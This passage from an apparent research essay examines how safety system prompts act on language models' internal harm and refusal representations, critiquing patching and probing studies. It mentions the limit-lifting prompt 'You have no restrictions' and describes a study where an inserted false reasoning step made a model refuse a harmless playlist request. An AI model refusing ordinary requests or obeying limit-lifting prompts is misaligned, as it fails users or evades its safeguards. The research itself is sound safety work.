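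Restoring the refusal score is less informative. That score lies close to the output, so restoring it should cancel most of the prompt's effect on refusals, whatever the cause. If much of the effect remains, the prompt must also work in some way that the refusal direction doesn't capture.

The harm score may change after the experimenter sets it, because later layers can recompute it from the request and the formatting tokens can take in information about harm from other tokens. The experimenter would have to hold the score at its old value in several layers and at several tokens, which makes the run less natural. Measuring the score only at the last token before the answer would not be a good substitute. Reblitz-Richardson found that internal states there vary in so few ways that the usual test for moral content can't distinguish a direction that represents moral content from one that doesn't.

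The separate effects of the harm score and the link also need not add up to the total effect. Suppose the prompt raises the harm score of a harmful request from 2 to 3 and the link from 0.5 to 1, so that the refusal score rises from 1 to 3. Putting the new harm score into the neutral run raises the refusal score by 0.5, a quarter of the total effect. Restoring the old harm score in the safety run lowers the refusal score by 1, half of the total effect. The two estimates differ because the harm score and the link interact, as prompts and reasoning traces do.

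Such interactions can be large in real models. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads in both directions and ranked them by their effects in each direction. When the two prompts were nearly identical, the rankings agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.996 on one task. On another task, where the prompts differed more, the correlation in GPT-2 medium was 0.15. A safety prompt and a neutral paragraph differ in many words, so the experimenter should patch in both directions and report both results.

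Interactions between components can also hide one that matters. In GPT-2 small, certain backup heads have little measured effect until the experimenter disables the heads whose work they can take over. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (Ganguli and Moraffah, 2026) patched parts of a model between harmful requests and nearly identical harmless ones. Late MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, had clear effects, while most attention blocks had almost none. Attention may still be necessary if several blocks can do the same job, as the backup heads can in GPT-2 small. The study's measure also counted any change in next-word probabilities, including changes caused by the different topics of the two requests.

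The bank could run the same experiment, replacing the harm score with a nationality score and the refusal score with an approval score. Its instruction might lower the nationality score, or leave it unchanged and weaken its link to approval. Either would make the decision fairer, so the instruction may be working even if a probe can still detect the applicant's nationality.

### What researchers have measured so far

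No published study appears to measure how far a safety prompt moves a model's representations of harm and refusal and then patch each one back. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests hidden in codes, explains why refusal rates can't replace such a study. A change in refusals could come from the model's representation of harm or from how the model later uses that representation, and the two call for different remedies. The study used a probe to try to distinguish them, but the result was withdrawn because the probe did not meet the study's standards.

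The closest work seems to be Usama and Chang's *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026). They gave 17 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, 100 general questions under 20 system prompts. For each layer, they measured how similar the pattern of internal states was with and without the system prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted the layer as changed if the similarity fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts changed an average of 50.3% of layers. Safety prompts changed 7.3%, about the same as minimal prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" (4.9%).

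A probe could still identify the category of prompt the model had received, with at least 85% accuracy at every layer. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply, and that this explains why jailbreaks succeed so often. The measurements don't support such a broad conclusion, because the probe may have detected only that particular words were in the input. *CogBias* reports the same suspicion about its first classifier.

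The similarity measure also misses the kind of change that matters most here, a uniform shift toward refusal. It subtracts the average state across tokens before comparing the two runs, so it would be exactly 1, indicating no change, even if a safety prompt moved every token's state equally far in that direction. The questions were mostly ordinary ones about facts, reasoning and writing, so a safety prompt was rarely relevant.

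The prompt "You have no restrictions" affected almost the same layers as the safety prompts, with an average correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang interpret this as evidence that opposite instructions use the same pathways. But two prompts can change the same layers by the same amount while one moves the model toward refusal and the other moves it away. Their patching experiment doesn't settle whether the pathways are the same, because it used ten programming tasks and measured how much of the output looked like code.

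### Instructions that select a pathway

An instruction could strengthen the link between harm and refusal only by changing how the model processes what comes after it. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that simple instructions can do this. They gave OLMo-2 models the same query with different instructions, such as naming an animal's typical colour or stating whether it can fly. They then replaced the instruction with a filler token and patched in the internal state from the instruction's last token. This made the correct answer more likely, so this single state contained much of what the model needed from the instruction.

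The gain from patching two layers together was often larger than the sum of the gains from patching each alone. An experimenter who tested one layer at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that the instruction's representation hardly matters.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced how information moved from the instruction to the answer. The model used mostly the same attention heads for different instructions in the early layers, but different heads in later layers. They conclude that an instruction's representation determines which circuit the model uses to process the query. If safety prompts work this way, a prompt could make the model use information about harm that it would otherwise ignore, without improving that information.

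This remains a hypothesis for safety prompts, since the tasks were simple and had one-word answers. The tracing used only models with one billion parameters and followed only the tokens that received the most attention, although tokens with small attention weights can matter. Researchers could test the hypothesis by replacing a safety prompt with a filler token and patching in the state from the prompt's last token. If refusals rose only for harmful requests, the state would seem to carry something like a rule about harm, while an equal rise for harmless requests would suggest a general push toward refusal.

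### Following a safety signal through the trace

All these measurements come from before the model starts to write. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) introduced Concept Walk in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* to follow a direction through the reasoning trace. They calculated a safety direction from pairs of safe and unsafe playlist requests. At each step of Qwen3-4B's reasoning, they averaged the internal states and measured how closely the average aligned with that direction.

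Halfway through the trace, the researchers inserted a mistaken step. When a user asked for classic rock songs, for example, the inserted step was a statement that the request broke the rules and the model should not answer. The model accepted this and refused, and its safety signal rose and stayed changed for many steps. When another user asked for a bar crawl playlist, the same insertion changed the signal only briefly, and the model went back to choosing songs.

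The researchers call cases like the classic rock request hard and cases like the bar crawl easy. They conclude that the written reasoning influences the decision in hard cases but has little effect on it in easy ones. However, they defined a case as hard if the insertion changed the outcome. A model that ends up refusing will probably go on writing about rules and refusal, which would keep the signal high. The contrast between hard and easy cases therefore results partly from how the researchers defined them.

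The bar crawl trace was probably not "decorative" either. After the error was inserted, the model wrote that it should check whether the request broke any rules, noted that playlists were a common request, and decided it was safe to proceed. It seems to have corrected the error by reasoning in writing, whereas in the classic rock case it followed a false verdict. A model can resist an inserted error by ignoring the trace or by reasoning well within it.

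The safety direction may not represent safety alone. The researchers chose it from many candidates partly because removing it suppressed refusals, so it could be closer to Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction than to their harmfulness direction. They also calculated it while the model answered without written reasoning, so it may represent something different when the model reasons at length.

Concept Walk would be more useful for studying safety prompts if it tracked the harm and refusal directions separately. If the prompt makes the model deliberate about harm, the harm score should change when the trace reaches a relevant fact, such as the purpose of a chemical, and the refusal score should follow. If the refusal score is already high at the first word and stays there throughout the trace, the prompt probably determined the refusal before the written reasoning began. The experimenter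 would still have to patch the scores at those points, because a score can rise when the model writes a word such as "dangerous", even if the word doesn't affect the decision.
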